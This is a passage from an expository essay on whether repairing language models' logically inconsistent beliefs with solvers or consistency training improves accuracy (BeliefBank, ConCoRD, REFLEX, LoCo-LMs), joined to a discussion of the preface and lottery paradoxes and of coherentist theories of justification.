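| Macaw-Large | Hand-collected | 86.2 | 93.4 |
| Macaw-3B | None | 85.5 | 87.1 |
| Macaw-3B | Inferred | 93.1 | 94.7 |
| Macaw-3B | Hand-collected | 90.5 | 93.6 |

For Macaw-Large, the hand-collected rules gave slightly higher consistency than the inferred rules, but an F1 more than five points lower. Anyone choosing by consistency would have picked the less accurate version. For Macaw-3B, the inferred rules were better on both measures, so this trade-off does not always occur.

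Mitchell and colleagues found the F1 result surprising and suggest that detecting relations between sentences and filtering out doubtful ones may work better here than "rigid adherence to the logical connections" fixed in advance. ConCoRD discards any relation that the inference model predicts with confidence below a tuned threshold, about 0.86 for Macaw-Large. The inference model also compares particular sentences, such as "a penguin is a bird" and "a penguin can fly", so it may recognise an exception that a general rule about birds would miss.

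Many of the silver labels came from the hand-collected rules, so the test should have favoured a solver that enforced those rules. That solver still had the lower F1 with both models. Rules that generate mostly correct labels from true starting facts can still lead a solver to wrong answers when it starts from a model's mistakes.

### What a net score hides

An accuracy score after repair combines the answers that the software corrected with the ones it made wrong. Mitchell and colleagues are unusual in counting the two separately. On the animal and plant questions with Macaw-3B, about 72% of the changes were improvements. In a second test, on questions about pictures, ConCoRD improved 576 answers and worsened 238. In a third, where the solver also received a relevant sentence from a reference text, it improved 168 and worsened 69. In all three tests, close to 30% of the counted changes made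 the answer worse.

ConCoRD raised the accuracy of LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images, from 65.6% to 70.6% on 6,751 questions. This was a net gain of 338 correct answers, but many more answers changed. ConCoRD corrected 576 wrong answers and made 238 right answers wrong, for a total of 814 changes, or about 12% of all answers.

Kassner and colleagues report only net accuracy for REFLEX, and it hardly moved. The changes amount to about two more correct answers among 339 questions, five more among 500, and two fewer among 784. These figures don't show how often REFLEX changed a right answer to a wrong one, which matters to someone relying on an individual answer. A net gain of five could mean that REFLEX corrected five answers and made none wrong, or that it corrected 50 and made 45 wrong.

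REFLEX's consistency score covers the rules in the whole network of beliefs, while its accuracy score covers only the option that REFLEX finally selects. If a repair makes 20 supporting beliefs false without changing the selected option, accuracy stays the same. The results therefore show that the network became more consistent while the final answers stayed about as accurate, but they don't show whether the beliefs in the network became truer.

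Much of the gain in consistency came from rules that contain no information about the world. For every sentence, REFLEX adds its negation and a rule that exactly one of the two should be true. When Kassner and colleagues removed these rules on one dataset, consistency fell from 96.1 to 90.4. Removing the rules that link premises to conclusions lowered it only to 93.8. A rule against affirming both "ice melts" and "ice does not melt" is certainly correct, but it doesn't indicate which to keep.

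In the 50 wrong answers that Kassner and colleagues examined, uncorrected false beliefs (about 30%) were not the only cause. They also found:

- **Missing rules (about 30%).** One question asked which loss a human cannot survive: the liver, a lung or a kidney. REFLEX chose the lung, because its network had no rule saying that a person with two lungs can survive losing one.
- **Bad rules (about 10%).** The model combined "some animals catch their prey with trickery" with "a spider is a kind of animal" to conclude that spiders do so. The solver sometimes fails to reject such a rule when the model holds it strongly.
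- **Ambiguous statements (about 10%).** The model read a statement differently from the question's author, as with "always" in the freshwater question.
- **More than one valid answer (about 10%).** Asked what could fill a beach ball, REFLEX found good reasons for both oxygen and water, but the answer key accepts only oxygen.

These shares are approximate, and one question can fall under several headings. Missing rules are especially hard to detect from a consistency score, because a rule that isn't in the network can't be violated. Fallacious rules can raise the score, since a satisfied rule counts towards consistency whether or not it is valid. The analysis covers only the questions REFLEX got wrong, so it doesn't show how many of them the model had answered correctly before the repair.

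Several differences could explain why BeliefBank gained so much more accuracy than REFLEX. BeliefBank's rules came from people, nearly all of its model's errors went in the same direction, and Kassner and colleagues graded every sentence instead of only the final choice. No experiment separates these causes. ConCoRD's picture test shows that accuracy can improve without hand-collected rules, but its rules came from a second model, while REFLEX's came from the model that gave the answers.

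### Training on the rules

A model can also learn to satisfy constraints during training, so that no solver has to change its answers afterwards. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, introduced models of this kind under the name LoCo-LMs. Their training penalises a model according to the probability it gives to combinations of labels that break a rule:

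loss = −ln(probability that the model's labels satisfy the rule).

Suppose the model gives "a daffodil is a flower" a probability of 0.9 and "a daffodil is mortal" a probability of 0.4. The rule "if a daffodil is a flower, a daffodil is mortal" fails only if a daffodil is a flower but not mortal, which has probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.46, and the loss is 0.78.

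Training can lower this loss either by raising the probability that a daffodil is mortal to 0.94 or by lowering the probability that a daffodil is a flower to 0.09. Either change alone reduces the chance of a violation to 0.054 and the loss to 0.06, so the loss falls by the same amount whether the model learns a truth or a falsehood.

Calanzone and colleagues recognised that the loss on its own "can hinder factuality", so they added known facts to the rules. Once the training includes the fact that a daffodil is a flower, only the combination in which both sentences are true counts as a success. The first change now gives a loss of 0.17 and the second a loss of 3.32, so training favours the first, which is correct.

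With these facts included, Calanzone and colleagues trained Macaw-Large on BeliefBank's facts about seven animals and plants and tested it on facts about 85. The method raised F1 from 81 to 96 and consistency from 83 to 99, while ConCoRD scored 91 on both. Ordinary training on the same facts, without the rules, reduced F1 to 3, because only about a tenth of the facts were true and the model learned to deny almost everything. That model still satisfied 72% of the rules that applied.

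The LoCo-LM was not more accurate in every setting. When Calanzone and colleagues instead trained on a random tenth of the available facts, it was more consistent than the conventionally trained model (93 versus 90) but slightly less accurate (89 versus 91).

In the conference version, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, applied the method to Llama 2, a more general language model, in its version with 7 billion parameters. They trained separate copies on different rules, with these results:

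| Rules used in training | F1 | Consistency on negations | Consistency on implications |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 34 | 45 |
| Negations | 22 | 48 | 14 |
| Implications with known facts | 98 | 1 | 99 |
| Both kinds, with known facts | 75 | 82 | 76 |

Both consistency columns measure agreement among the model's own answers. Training the model only to give opposite answers to a sentence and its negation made it more consistent about negations but less accurate. The table shows this fall in accuracy, although the accompanying text describes an improvement. Training on implications and known facts gave the highest accuracy but almost no consistency about negations. Adding the negation rules raised that consistency to 82 but lowered F1 from 98 to 75.

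The copy with an F1 of 98 is less reliable than that score suggests, because it almost always gave a sentence and its negation the same label. If it correctly affirmed that an albatross is a bird, it would usually also affirm that an albatross is not a bird. The F1 score didn't include the negated sentences, so those errors didn't count. Here the consistency score reveals them, although it doesn't show which sentence in each pair is wrong.

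BeliefBank's inferred labels are an even greater concern for these results than for the solver's, because the model is trained to follow the same rules that produced some of the labels it is tested on. Calanzone and colleagues say their method assumes the rules are correct, and warn that training on incorrect rules can damage both consistency and fluency.

### Tests on newer models

Few researchers have tested belief repair on newer models. Kassner and colleagues expected REFLEX to make larger models more consistent too, but left testing this to others. Two years later, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) still presented BeliefBank, ConCoRD and LoCo-LMs as methods for logical consistency. *Position* (2026) argues for training models to be consistent across inputs in general, but not perfectly consistent. The newer repair experiments differ from the BeliefBank ones in important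 ways, and none includes the strongest models of late 2026.

Salla and colleagues tested reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 on groups of related questions about a written case, such as a schedule or a set of access rules. Without repair, DeepSeek-R1 answered 80% of the questions correctly, and 56% of its answer sets were free of contradictions. When a solver checked and repaired its answers, accuracy rose to 85% and the share of consistent sets rose to 94%.

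Other methods reached the same accuracy with far less consistency. Asking DeepSeek-R1 to reason step by step gave 84% accuracy, with 60% of answer sets consistent. Taking the majority answer from 20 attempts at each question was the most accurate method, at 86%, but only 63% of answer sets were consistent. The other four models in the main comparison showed the same pattern.

Even the five-point gain from repair is weak evidence that repair would make a model's beliefs about the world more accurate. In these tests, an answer is correct if it follows from the written premises, which the solver holds fixed. An answer that contradicts them is wrong by definition, so the solver has a source of truth that BeliefBank and REFLEX lack when they work from a model's own opinions.

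*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) studies the related task of removing claims until the rest are consistent. Its method, which uses a language model to find small groups of conflicting claims, preserved substantially more valid claims than asking a model to judge the whole set at once. Counting the valid claims that remain guards against the trivial solution of deleting everything.

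Letting a model reason for longer can also make it more consistent but less accurate. When Gu and Chen turned on extended reasoning in GPT-5.4-mini, the share of question groups it answered correctly in every wording rose from 60.3% to 85.4%, but its accuracy on the original wordings fell. The larger GPT-5.4 also lost accuracy, and its consistency did not improve overall.

In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) repaired models' beliefs about the real world, though only beliefs about how things are ordered. For every pair of US states, they asked models which lies further east and which lies further north. Contradictory answers form a loop, such as A east of B, B east of C, and C east of A. Their software finds an order that fits most of the answers and reverses those that conflict with it. The inconsistency score is the number of reversed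 answers divided by the number of pairs.

After the repair, every model's answers formed a perfectly consistent map, but the maps varied in accuracy. GPT-4o's inconsistency scores had been below 2% before the repair, and its map resembled the real United States with some local errors. The much smaller Qwen2-7B had scored 74% for east–west and 21% for north–south, and its map placed the states almost at random. Lin and colleagues conclude that repair can recover the true order when errors are sparse. The amount of repair a model needed was therefore a better guide to its accuracy than its consistency afterwards.

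Inconsistency does not reveal errors that are systematic. Lin and colleagues report that many models confuse east and west when they compare negative longitudes, such as −82° and −91°. A model that made this mistake on every pair of states would produce a mirror image of the United States, with California on the east coast. Its answers would contain no loops, so its inconsistency score would be zero and the software would change nothing.

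## Why the most accurate set of beliefs can be inconsistent

A model that always confuses east and west produces a consistent map that is wrong. Conversely, someone who judges each sentence as well as the evidence allows can end up with beliefs that cannot all be true. Two examples that philosophers have discussed since the 1960s suggest that removing an inconsistency can lower accuracy, even for someone who knows exactly how probable each sentence is.

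### The preface and the lottery

Authors of academic books often thank their colleagues in the preface and take the blame for any errors that remain. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, noticed that an author who sincerely admits to errors holds incompatible beliefs:

1. The author reasonably believes each statement in the book.
2. Readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author also reasonably believes that at least one statement in this book is false.
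3. If at least one statement is false, the statements are not all true.
4. The author therefore reasonably believes every statement in the book and also that they are not all true.

Suppose the book contains 500 statements, each with an independent 99% chance of being true. On average, 495 are true, and the chance that at least one is false is over 99%. Withdrawing the preface's admission that the book contains an error would make the author's beliefs consistent, but that admission is at least as likely to be true as any statement in the book.

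Makinson tentatively answers that each belief can be rational even though the set is not. He accepts the implication, which he calls "perhaps unwelcome", that the author must change some beliefs to have a rational set, but he gives no method for choosing which.

The lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg first published in 1961, reaches a similar result from a rule about probability. Kyburg (2013), in *Probabilistic Acceptance*, states it for any threshold, but a threshold of 99.9% will do:

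1. It is reasonable to accept any statement that is at least 99.9% probable.
2. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing.
3. It is therefore reasonable to accept, of each ticket, that it will lose.
4. It is also reasonable to accept that one of the tickets will win.

These 1,001 statements cannot all be true. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a larger lottery creates the same conflict.

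Several philosophers have tried to keep the accepted statements consistent by changing the rule in the first premise, and Kyburg describes the drawbacks. One revised rule is to accept a probable statement only if it doesn't contradict those already accepted. Someone who went through the tickets in order would then accept that the first 999 will lose, and have to conclude that the last one will win. That conclusion has a probability of 0.1%, and going through the tickets in a different order would have led to a different winner.

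Keith Lehrer proposed accepting a statement only if it is more probable than every statement that conflicts with it. In a fair lottery, we can accept nothing about any single ticket under this rule. But if the tickets' chances differ slightly, we can rule out the least likely ticket, then the next least likely, and so on until we accept that the most likely ticket will win, however small its chance.

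John Pollock's principle of collective defeat rejects all the conflicting beliefs. According to *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (2013), if this principle were applied to the preface paradox, the author would not be justified in believing any statement in the book. Pollock therefore treats the lottery and preface paradoxes differently, arguing that when one lottery ticket loses, the others become more likely to win. Kyburg replies that in many real lotteries the tickets win or lose independently, and the paradox arises there too.

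### Three answers, one of them right

The same conflict arises in a multiple-choice question. Suppose exactly one of three answers is right, and their probabilities of being right are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Each answer is more likely wrong than right, so the best label for each one, taken alone, is "false". Labelling all three "false" is inconsistent, because one of them must be right, but it gives 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.0 correct labels on average. The best consistent option is to label the first answer "true" and the others "false", which gives an average of 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.8.

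| Labelling | Correct labels on average | Chance that all three are correct | F1 over many such questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject all three | 2.0 | 0% | 0 |
| Affirm only the first | 1.8 | 40% | 0.40 |
| Affirm only the second | 1.6 | 30% | 0.30 |
| Affirm all three | 1.0 | 0% | 0.50 |

REFLEX must accept at least one option, so it could not return the first row. With these probabilities, its highest possible score is 1.8, and the option it accepted would be wrong 60% of the time. The rule suits REFLEX's purpose, because a multiple-choice test gives no credit for rejecting every option. But readers would be mistaken to treat the accepted option as something the system has found to be true, because the rule required it to accept one.

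The most accurate labelling also depends on the score. The BeliefBank experiments used F1, which gives no credit for correct denials, so rejecting every answer scores zero. Affirming all three answers scores highest because it always includes the right one, although only a third of the affirmed answers are true. This labelling is also inconsistent, since only one answer can be right. So the consistent labelling scores lower than rejecting all three answers when correct denials count, and lower than affirming all three under F1.

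Making a set of beliefs consistent can lower its overall accuracy only slightly and still introduce a belief that is almost certainly false. In the lottery with 1,000 tickets, predicting that every ticket will lose gives 999 correct labels. A consistent labelling, which names one winner and rejects the rest, gives about 998 on average, but the ticket it names is almost certain to lose.

### The likeliest set and the likeliest labels

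In the three-answer example, affirming only the first answer maximises the chance that all three labels are correct. Rejecting all three maximises the expected number of correct labels, even though at least one of them must be wrong. Even with ideal weights, a repair that minimises the total penalty finds the most probable consistent set, so here it would affirm only the first answer.

The most probable set of labels can differ from the set with the most correct labels on average, even when both are consistent. Suppose an animal is a penguin with probability 0.4, some other bird with probability 0.3, and not a bird with probability 0.3. The most probable complete description is that it is a bird and a penguin. That description gets 1.1 labels right on average, because "it is a bird" has a probability of 0.7 and "it is a penguin" has a probability of 0.4. Saying that it is a bird but not a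 penguin gets 1.3 right on average. A solver with perfect weights would still choose the first description and so say that the animal is a penguin, which is probably false.

A rule that links two sentences and is certain to be true never forces a choice between consistency and the number of correct labels. For example, the rule "if X is a penguin, X is a bird" makes "X is a bird" at least as probable as "X is a penguin". Someone who affirms exactly the sentences with probabilities above 0.5 will therefore never affirm that X is a penguin and deny that it is a bird. Similarly, if X can't be both a bird and a fish, the two probabilities add up to at most 1, so they can't both be above 0.5.

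Accuracy and consistency can conflict only when a rule links three or more sentences, such as "at least one of these three answers is right" or a rule that draws a conclusion from two premises. If two premises each have a probability of 0.6, the probability that both are true may be as low as 0.2. The most accurate labels, chosen separately for each sentence, may then affirm both premises and deny a conclusion that follows from them.

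This lets us tell which violations reveal a mistake. If a model affirms that a poodle is a dog but denies that it is a mammal, at least one of those labels must differ from the one that correct probabilities would give. If it rejects three options, one of which must be right, each rejection may still be the best label available. Most of BeliefBank's rules link two sentences, but those that go from a feature back to a list of animals link more, as do REFLEX's rules for premises and options.

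### Accuracy and evidence as the standard

If inconsistent beliefs can be the most accurate ones, some other standard has to separate good sets from bad ones. Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, derives one from the aim of believing truths and avoiding falsehoods. Each true belief earns R points, each false belief loses W points, and a proposition that a person doesn't believe counts for nothing. If a proposition has probability P, the expected score for believing it is

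R × P − W × (1 − P),

which is positive when P is greater than W ÷ (R + W). The total is the sum of the scores for the separate beliefs, so each belief can be judged alone. With R = 1 and W = 1.5, for example, the threshold is 0.6.

Suppose again that exactly one of three answers is right, but that all three are equally likely. Each has a 2/3 chance of being wrong, which is above the threshold. A person who follows the threshold rule believes that the first answer is wrong, the second is wrong, the third is wrong, and one of them is right. Whichever answer is right, three of these four beliefs are true and one is false, so the score is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. A person whose only belief is that one of the answers is right has consistent beliefs but scores 1.

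Easwaran calls a set of beliefs "strongly coherent" if no other set would score at least as well in every possible situation and better in at least one. Unlike coherence in the usual sense, this doesn't require the beliefs to be consistent or to support each other. The four beliefs about the answers are strongly coherent, but believing both a proposition and its negation is not when W is larger than R, because the pair always loses points and believing neither would score better.

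The standard also fits with following the evidence. Easwaran proves that a set of beliefs is strongly coherent if it contains exactly the propositions whose probability is above the threshold, provided that every possible situation has a nonzero probability. Someone who believes exactly what the evidence makes probable enough therefore meets the standard, even if those beliefs are inconsistent. Easwaran and Branden Fitelson developed the connection with evidence further in joint work.

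This threshold rule is a version of the Lockean thesis, the view that one should believe something if and only if one is confident enough of it. Easwaran associates the thesis with Richard Foley. Dorst, in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, also argues that the thesis follows from the aim of being accurate. Niko Kolodny goes further and holds, as Daoust reports, that there is no reason to be consistent as such, only reasons to gain true beliefs and avoid false ones.

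Strong coherence is still a weak test. Someone could pick any possible situation, however improbable, and believe everything that would be true in it. If that situation were actual, no other set of beliefs would score as well, so the set is strongly coherent. Like the consistency score, the test can't distinguish beliefs that are true from beliefs that would be true in a different situation.

### Reasoning from inconsistent beliefs

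The main objection to holding inconsistent beliefs is that people use beliefs as premises. In standard logic, any conclusion follows from inconsistent premises. Someone who believes that each of three answers is wrong, but also that one of them is right, could combine these beliefs to prove that whales are fish. A plan built on conflicting assumptions may fail no matter how accurate they are on average.

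Kyburg replies by limiting how many beliefs one combines. If a statement is at least 99% probable, so is anything that follows from it alone. But if an argument uses k premises, each at least 99% probable, its conclusion is only guaranteed a probability of at least 1 − 0.01k. This minimum is 90% with 10 premises and falls to zero with 100. An argument would need at least 100 such premises to reach a contradiction, so short arguments remain fairly reliable even within an inconsistent set.

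This reply works only if the probabilities are that high. In the three-answer example, one answer is right, so rejecting two implies that the third is right. A system that keeps all three rejections therefore shouldn't combine them to draw further conclusions.

One can also require the assumptions in a particular argument or plan to be consistent without requiring the same of everything a person believes. An engineer who must choose one design load can use it in every calculation while doubting that it is exactly right. A student who must answer the multiple-choice question should pick the answer with a probability of 0.4 but need not believe it.

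A more thorough solution is to keep the probabilities, because the paradoxes arise when high probabilities are converted into outright beliefs that a statement is "true" or "false". The probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 add up to 1, so they are consistent with one answer being right. An author can likewise be 99% confident of each statement in a book and 99% confident that the book contains an error.

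Probabilities have their own consistency requirement. Giving both a sentence and its negation a probability of 0.6 breaks the rules of probability, and it is also less accurate than giving each 0.5. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower is better. Probabilities of 0.6 score 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whichever sentence is true, while probabilities of 0.5 score 0.50 either way. James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any probabilities that break the rules, there are others that are more accurate whatever the facts are. But probabilities can obey every rule and still be badly wrong, as when someone is 99% sure of a falsehood and 1% sure of its negation.

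### Whether language models ought to be coherent

These arguments concern people, who have a reason to want true beliefs. It is less obvious that a language model's beliefs ought to be coherent. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) call a thinker irrational if it fails to meet the norms of rationality, and call something arational if those norms don't apply to it, as with a toaster. They ask which category language models belong to.

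A newly trained language model has learned only to predict how text continues, and its training text contradicts itself. A model that reproduced these contradictions would be doing what it was trained to do, so it is hard to see why anyone should demand coherence from it. People, by contrast, learn from a world that contains no contradictions, even when their evidence about it conflicts.

Hofweber and colleagues conclude that models trained only to predict text are generally arational. They grant for the sake of argument that such a model may represent the world. But they hold that its representations aren't beliefs, because a false belief is defective, whereas these representations are defective only if they worsen its predictions.

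Hofweber and colleagues reach a different conclusion about models that developers have trained further to be truthful, including through human ratings of their answers. Part of the purpose of these models' internal states is to be true, so the states can be beliefs, and they should be logically consistent and follow the rules of probability. Connecting a model to the world through a camera, or training it on text chosen for being true, might have the same effect. They acknowledge that human ratings may reward what the raters believe rather than what is true.

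Even in these models, a contradiction may be a failure of rationality or a faithful copy of contradictions in the original training text. To tell which, researchers would have to control how incoherent the text was. In related work, the same team trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text for this purpose. The model's probabilities appeared to track the degree of incoherence in the text, which the team takes as largely favouring the view that the norms have an effect. But when the researchers changed some of the model's beliefs, it adjusted the rest far less well than an ideal reasoner would.

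Hofweber and colleagues don't think norms for revising beliefs over time apply to current models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model. But the norms for beliefs held at the same time apply no matter how the beliefs came about. If someone edits a model trained for truthfulness to correct one false belief, its beliefs should be coherent afterwards.

The preface paradox weakens part of Hofweber and colleagues' argument. They argue that beliefs should be logically consistent because beliefs aim at truth, and inconsistent beliefs can't all be true. This reasoning is persuasive for a sentence and its negation, where giving up the contradiction improves the expected score. But the most accurate large set of beliefs may include a guaranteed error, so the aim of truth doesn't by itself require the whole set to be consistent. Their case for the rules of probability is stronger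 because it uses Joyce's proof.

To apply those rules, they need a number for how strongly a model believes something. They ask the model whether a sentence is true, add up the probabilities of all the ways it might agree, and divide by the total for agreeing and disagreeing. If the model gives a probability of 0.6 to agreeing, 0.2 to disagreeing and 0.2 to replies that do neither, its degree of belief is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. The definition doesn't require the numbers for a sentence and its negation to add up to 1, so a model can fail the test. The method measures only the beliefs a model reveals in its answers and wouldn't work on a model that lies.

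Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a model trained only on prediction could still have beliefs, because it might track the truth in order to predict text, much as humans track the truth although natural selection favoured reproduction. They include coherence among their four standards partly because an observer could not tell what a model believed if it strongly believed "seven is larger than two" but not "two is smaller than or equal to seven".

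They ask only for beliefs that are coherent enough, since human beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. So an inconsistency like the preface author's wouldn't rule out a model having beliefs.

Herrmann and Levinstein consider accuracy, like coherence, insufficient on its own. In earlier work, they examined probes that other researchers had trained to separate true sentences from false ones. The probes were over 80% accurate on common facts, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%, even after they gave the probes some training on other negations.

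## Coherence theories of justification and the isolation objection

A rule such as "believe whatever is more than 60% probable" helps only someone who already has reasons to think some things probable. Most of those reasons are other beliefs, which need reasons of their own. *Coherentism* is the view that beliefs can justify one another by fitting together. Its critics object that beliefs may fit together perfectly and still have no connection with the world. Coherentists developed their theories for human beliefs, so the comparisons below with solvers and language models go beyond their claims.

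### The regress of reasons

In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology*, someone believes that tomorrow is Wednesday because today is Tuesday and Wednesday comes after Tuesday. These beliefs are good reasons only if they are justified themselves, so the person needs reasons for them, and then reasons for those reasons. James van Cleve, in *Why Coherence Is not Enough*, reduces this *regress problem* to four premises:

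1. Some beliefs are justified.
2. No belief is justified unless another belief serves as a reason for it.
3. A belief can justify another belief only if it is itself justified.
4. If A is a reason for B, then B cannot be a reason for A, either directly or through other beliefs.

If all four are true, every justified belief rests on an endless series of others. Infinitists accept this conclusion, and sceptics avoid it by denying that any belief is justified. Some philosophers reject the third premise and say the series can end in unjustified assumptions.

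*Foundationalists* reject the second premise. They hold that some beliefs, which they call basic, are justified without support from other beliefs. The strictest foundationalists, following Descartes, required basic beliefs to be self-evident, but very little of what people believe follows from self-evident beliefs. Moderate foundationalists accept basic beliefs that could be false, as long as they are justified well enough to count as knowledge. *Weak foundationalists* require only that a basic belief have slight credibility of its own, which agreement with other beliefs can raise.

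Coherentists reject the fourth premise. Laurence BonJour gave an influential defence of their view in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). Hauptli (2013) explains in *Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 5* that BonJour thought the regress arises only if justification runs in a line from one belief to the next. In conversation, people give one reason after another until they reach something the others accept. But BonJour held that when a person's whole body of beliefs is in question, coherence justifies the system first. A single belief is then justified because it belongs to the system and has inferential links to other beliefs in it.

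The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the reply that a system is coherent only because its beliefs support one another, so the justification is still circular. Belonging to a coherent system also can't be enough to justify a belief, because that belief can be the only one in the system that doesn't fit.

### BonJour's five criteria and the solver

BonJour gave five criteria for the coherence of a system. A solver that repairs a model's beliefs measures only some of them.

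| BonJour's criterion | What the solver and the consistency score measure |
|---|---|
| The beliefs are logically consistent | Violations of the rules that people or models supply |
| The beliefs are probabilistically consistent | Very little, since confidences only set the penalties |
| Many strong inferences connect the beliefs | Only the connections that fail |
| The beliefs do not split into unconnected groups | Nothing |
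| The system leaves few anomalies unexplained | Almost nothing |

Someone is probabilistically inconsistent if they believe it will rain and also believe rain is extremely improbable. A solver would detect this only if it had a rule connecting the two beliefs.

The solver also doesn't reward connections that hold. A belief set with 10 satisfied rules and one with 1,000 both have a consistency score of 1.0, although the second may be far more coherent by BonJour's standard. But counting connections would favor large systems merely for their size, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests dividing the number of connections by the number of beliefs.

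The solver does not require the beliefs to form one system. If no rule links the sentences about whales to the sentences about poodles, the solver in effect solves two separate problems and adds up the penalties. BeliefBank's backward rules come closest to detecting an anomaly, such as a tail that belongs to no known kind of animal.

BonJour particularly valued explanations, because a few principles can account for many different facts. But inferences that aren't explanations also make beliefs more coherent. If an owl sits on a four-foot pole and a mouse stands three feet from the base, Pythagoras's theorem implies that the animals are five feet apart, though it doesn't explain why they are there.

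In 1985, BonJour treated logical consistency as a requirement for coherence. Critics doubted that anyone meets this requirement or could check whether they do. Christopher Cherniak calculated that testing 138 beliefs with a full truth table would take more than 20 billion years, even if each row took only as long as light takes to cross a proton. Solvers can handle REFLEX's larger networks because they avoid listing every row. In 1989, BonJour agreed that the author in the preface paradox can be justified in holding inconsistent beliefs, and he stopped requiring consistency, the criterion that solvers measure best.

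### Two objections

The *isolation objection*, which BonJour called the input objection, concerns the connection between a system of beliefs and the world:

1. Coherence depends only on how the beliefs in a system relate to one another.
2. Beliefs can relate to one another in this way whatever the world is like.
3. The coherence of a system therefore gives no guidance, by itself, about the world.
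4. Whatever justifies a belief about the world must give some guidance about the world.
5. Coherence by itself therefore does not justify beliefs about the world.

Good novels illustrate the second premise. Elgin (2005) observes in *Non-Foundationalist Epistemology* that *Middlemarch* is far more coherent than most people's accounts of real events, but that this is no reason to believe the story. The novelist's skill explains the coherence. Elgin, who defends a theory close to coherentism, concludes that coherence supports an account only when the best explanation of the coherence is that the account is at least roughly true.

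Some critics object without mentioning truth. They find it implausible, even for someone whose experiences are all illusions, that the experience of seeing a computer plays no part in justifying the belief that a computer is there.

The *alternative systems objection* concerns the choice between systems:

1. For any coherent system of beliefs, there are others that are just as coherent but incompatible with it.
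2. If coherence is enough for justification, the beliefs in each system would be justified if someone held them.
3. Few of these incompatible systems describe the world well.
4. Coherence is therefore a poor sign of truth and is not enough for justification.

BonJour pointed out that one can't produce another coherent system just by negating every belief in a coherent one, because the negations may not support or explain one another. But in some subjects a simple reversal does produce one. For example, a mirror-image map of the United States fits together exactly as well as the correct map.

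### How BonJour, Lehrer and Rescher replied

BonJour accepted that a justified system needs input from the world and tried to provide it without basic beliefs. He relied on *cognitively spontaneous beliefs*, which arise without inference or choice, as when someone looks at a desk and finds themselves believing that a red book is on it. Haack (1992), in *Coherentism Discomposed*, sets out how BonJour would justify this belief:

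1. I have a spontaneous visual belief that there is a red book on the desk.
2. The light is normal, and I have not taken any hallucinogenic drugs.
3. Spontaneous visual beliefs are usually true in these conditions.
4. There is therefore probably a red book on the desk.

A belief that comes from looking is still justified by other beliefs. BonJour added an Observation Requirement, which says that a justified system of beliefs must treat a reasonable variety of spontaneous beliefs as highly reliable. He argued that if a system meets this requirement and stays coherent over a long period of observation, the best explanation is that it roughly matches reality.

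Haack found that the requirement could be read in two ways. It might require people only to *believe* that they have spontaneous beliefs. This is consistent with coherentism, but it doesn't guarantee any input, because such a belief could be false. Or it might require people to actually *have* spontaneous beliefs. This guarantees input, but justification then depends partly on where beliefs come from, so the theory is no longer coherentist. Haack noticed that BonJour first wrote of "at least apparent input from the world" and later left out "at least apparent".

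The same distinction applies to a language model. Suppose a model affirms "my answers about animals come from reliable sources" and a solver adds this sentence to the belief set. The sentence would support the answers about animals and make the set more coherent. But it would be another answer from the same model, so it could also be false.

BonJour eventually accepted the criticism. In *Haack on Justification and Experience* (1997), he credits Haack among others with convincing him that no purely coherentist theory can guarantee input from the world. He had once argued that an arbitrary system would not stay coherent if someone actually believed and applied it, because the spontaneous beliefs it predicted would not occur. He now saw that this reply assumes people can tell which beliefs occur in them, and a coherentist can't take that for granted. If only the system's own beliefs about observation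 count, any number of rival systems can include similar beliefs. By 1999 he was calling the theory "pretty obviously untenable, indeed hopeless", in a passage quoted in *Coherentism*.

In Keith Lehrer's theory, a belief coheres with what a person accepts if the person can answer every objection to it, even if the whole system isn't coherent. Suppose someone claims to see a tree. A critic might object that the person is hallucinating, or that the person couldn't tell whether they were hallucinating. The claim is justified if what the person accepts is enough to answer both objections.

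Lehrer connected coherence with truth through people's beliefs about their own reliability. If someone correctly believes that they form true beliefs in certain conditions, the beliefs they form in those conditions are true. If they are wrong about their reliability, they lack knowledge but keep what Lehrer called personal justification. This explains how coherence can lead to truth, but only for people who really are reliable. A confident and consistently mistaken person could answer objections in the same words as a reliable one.

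Nicholas Rescher began with *truth-candidates*, which are propositions that have something in their favour but may conflict. Suppose the candidates are "whales are fish", "all fish have gills" and "whales have no gills". They can't all be true, but any two can. Rescher's method is to find every consistent set that would become contradictory if any other candidate were added, and then to choose the most plausible of these sets. Here there are three such sets, each with two members.

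A weighted MaxSAT solver makes the same kind of choice as Rescher, but by total weight rather than plausibility. The answers and rules it keeps are consistent, and restoring any it dropped would create a contradiction, because otherwise keeping it would have lowered the penalty.

In *Reply to Bonjour*, Rescher (1979) argues that the isolation objection doesn't apply to his theory, because by "coherent" he means coherent with plausible data. This connects justification to the world, provided that something about the world makes the data plausible.

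### Weak foundationalism and the crossword

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most influential coherence theorists, perhaps all, give a special role to beliefs that are close to experience. If that role includes some initial credibility, coherence adds to a belief's justification but is not its only source. Critics call theories of this kind weak foundationalism, because they give some beliefs support that doesn't come from coherence.

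Rescher rejected the label "modest foundationalism" for his view. He argued that everyone agrees factual knowledge needs inputs, and that foundationalism is a theory about what those inputs do, so accepting them did not make him a foundationalist.

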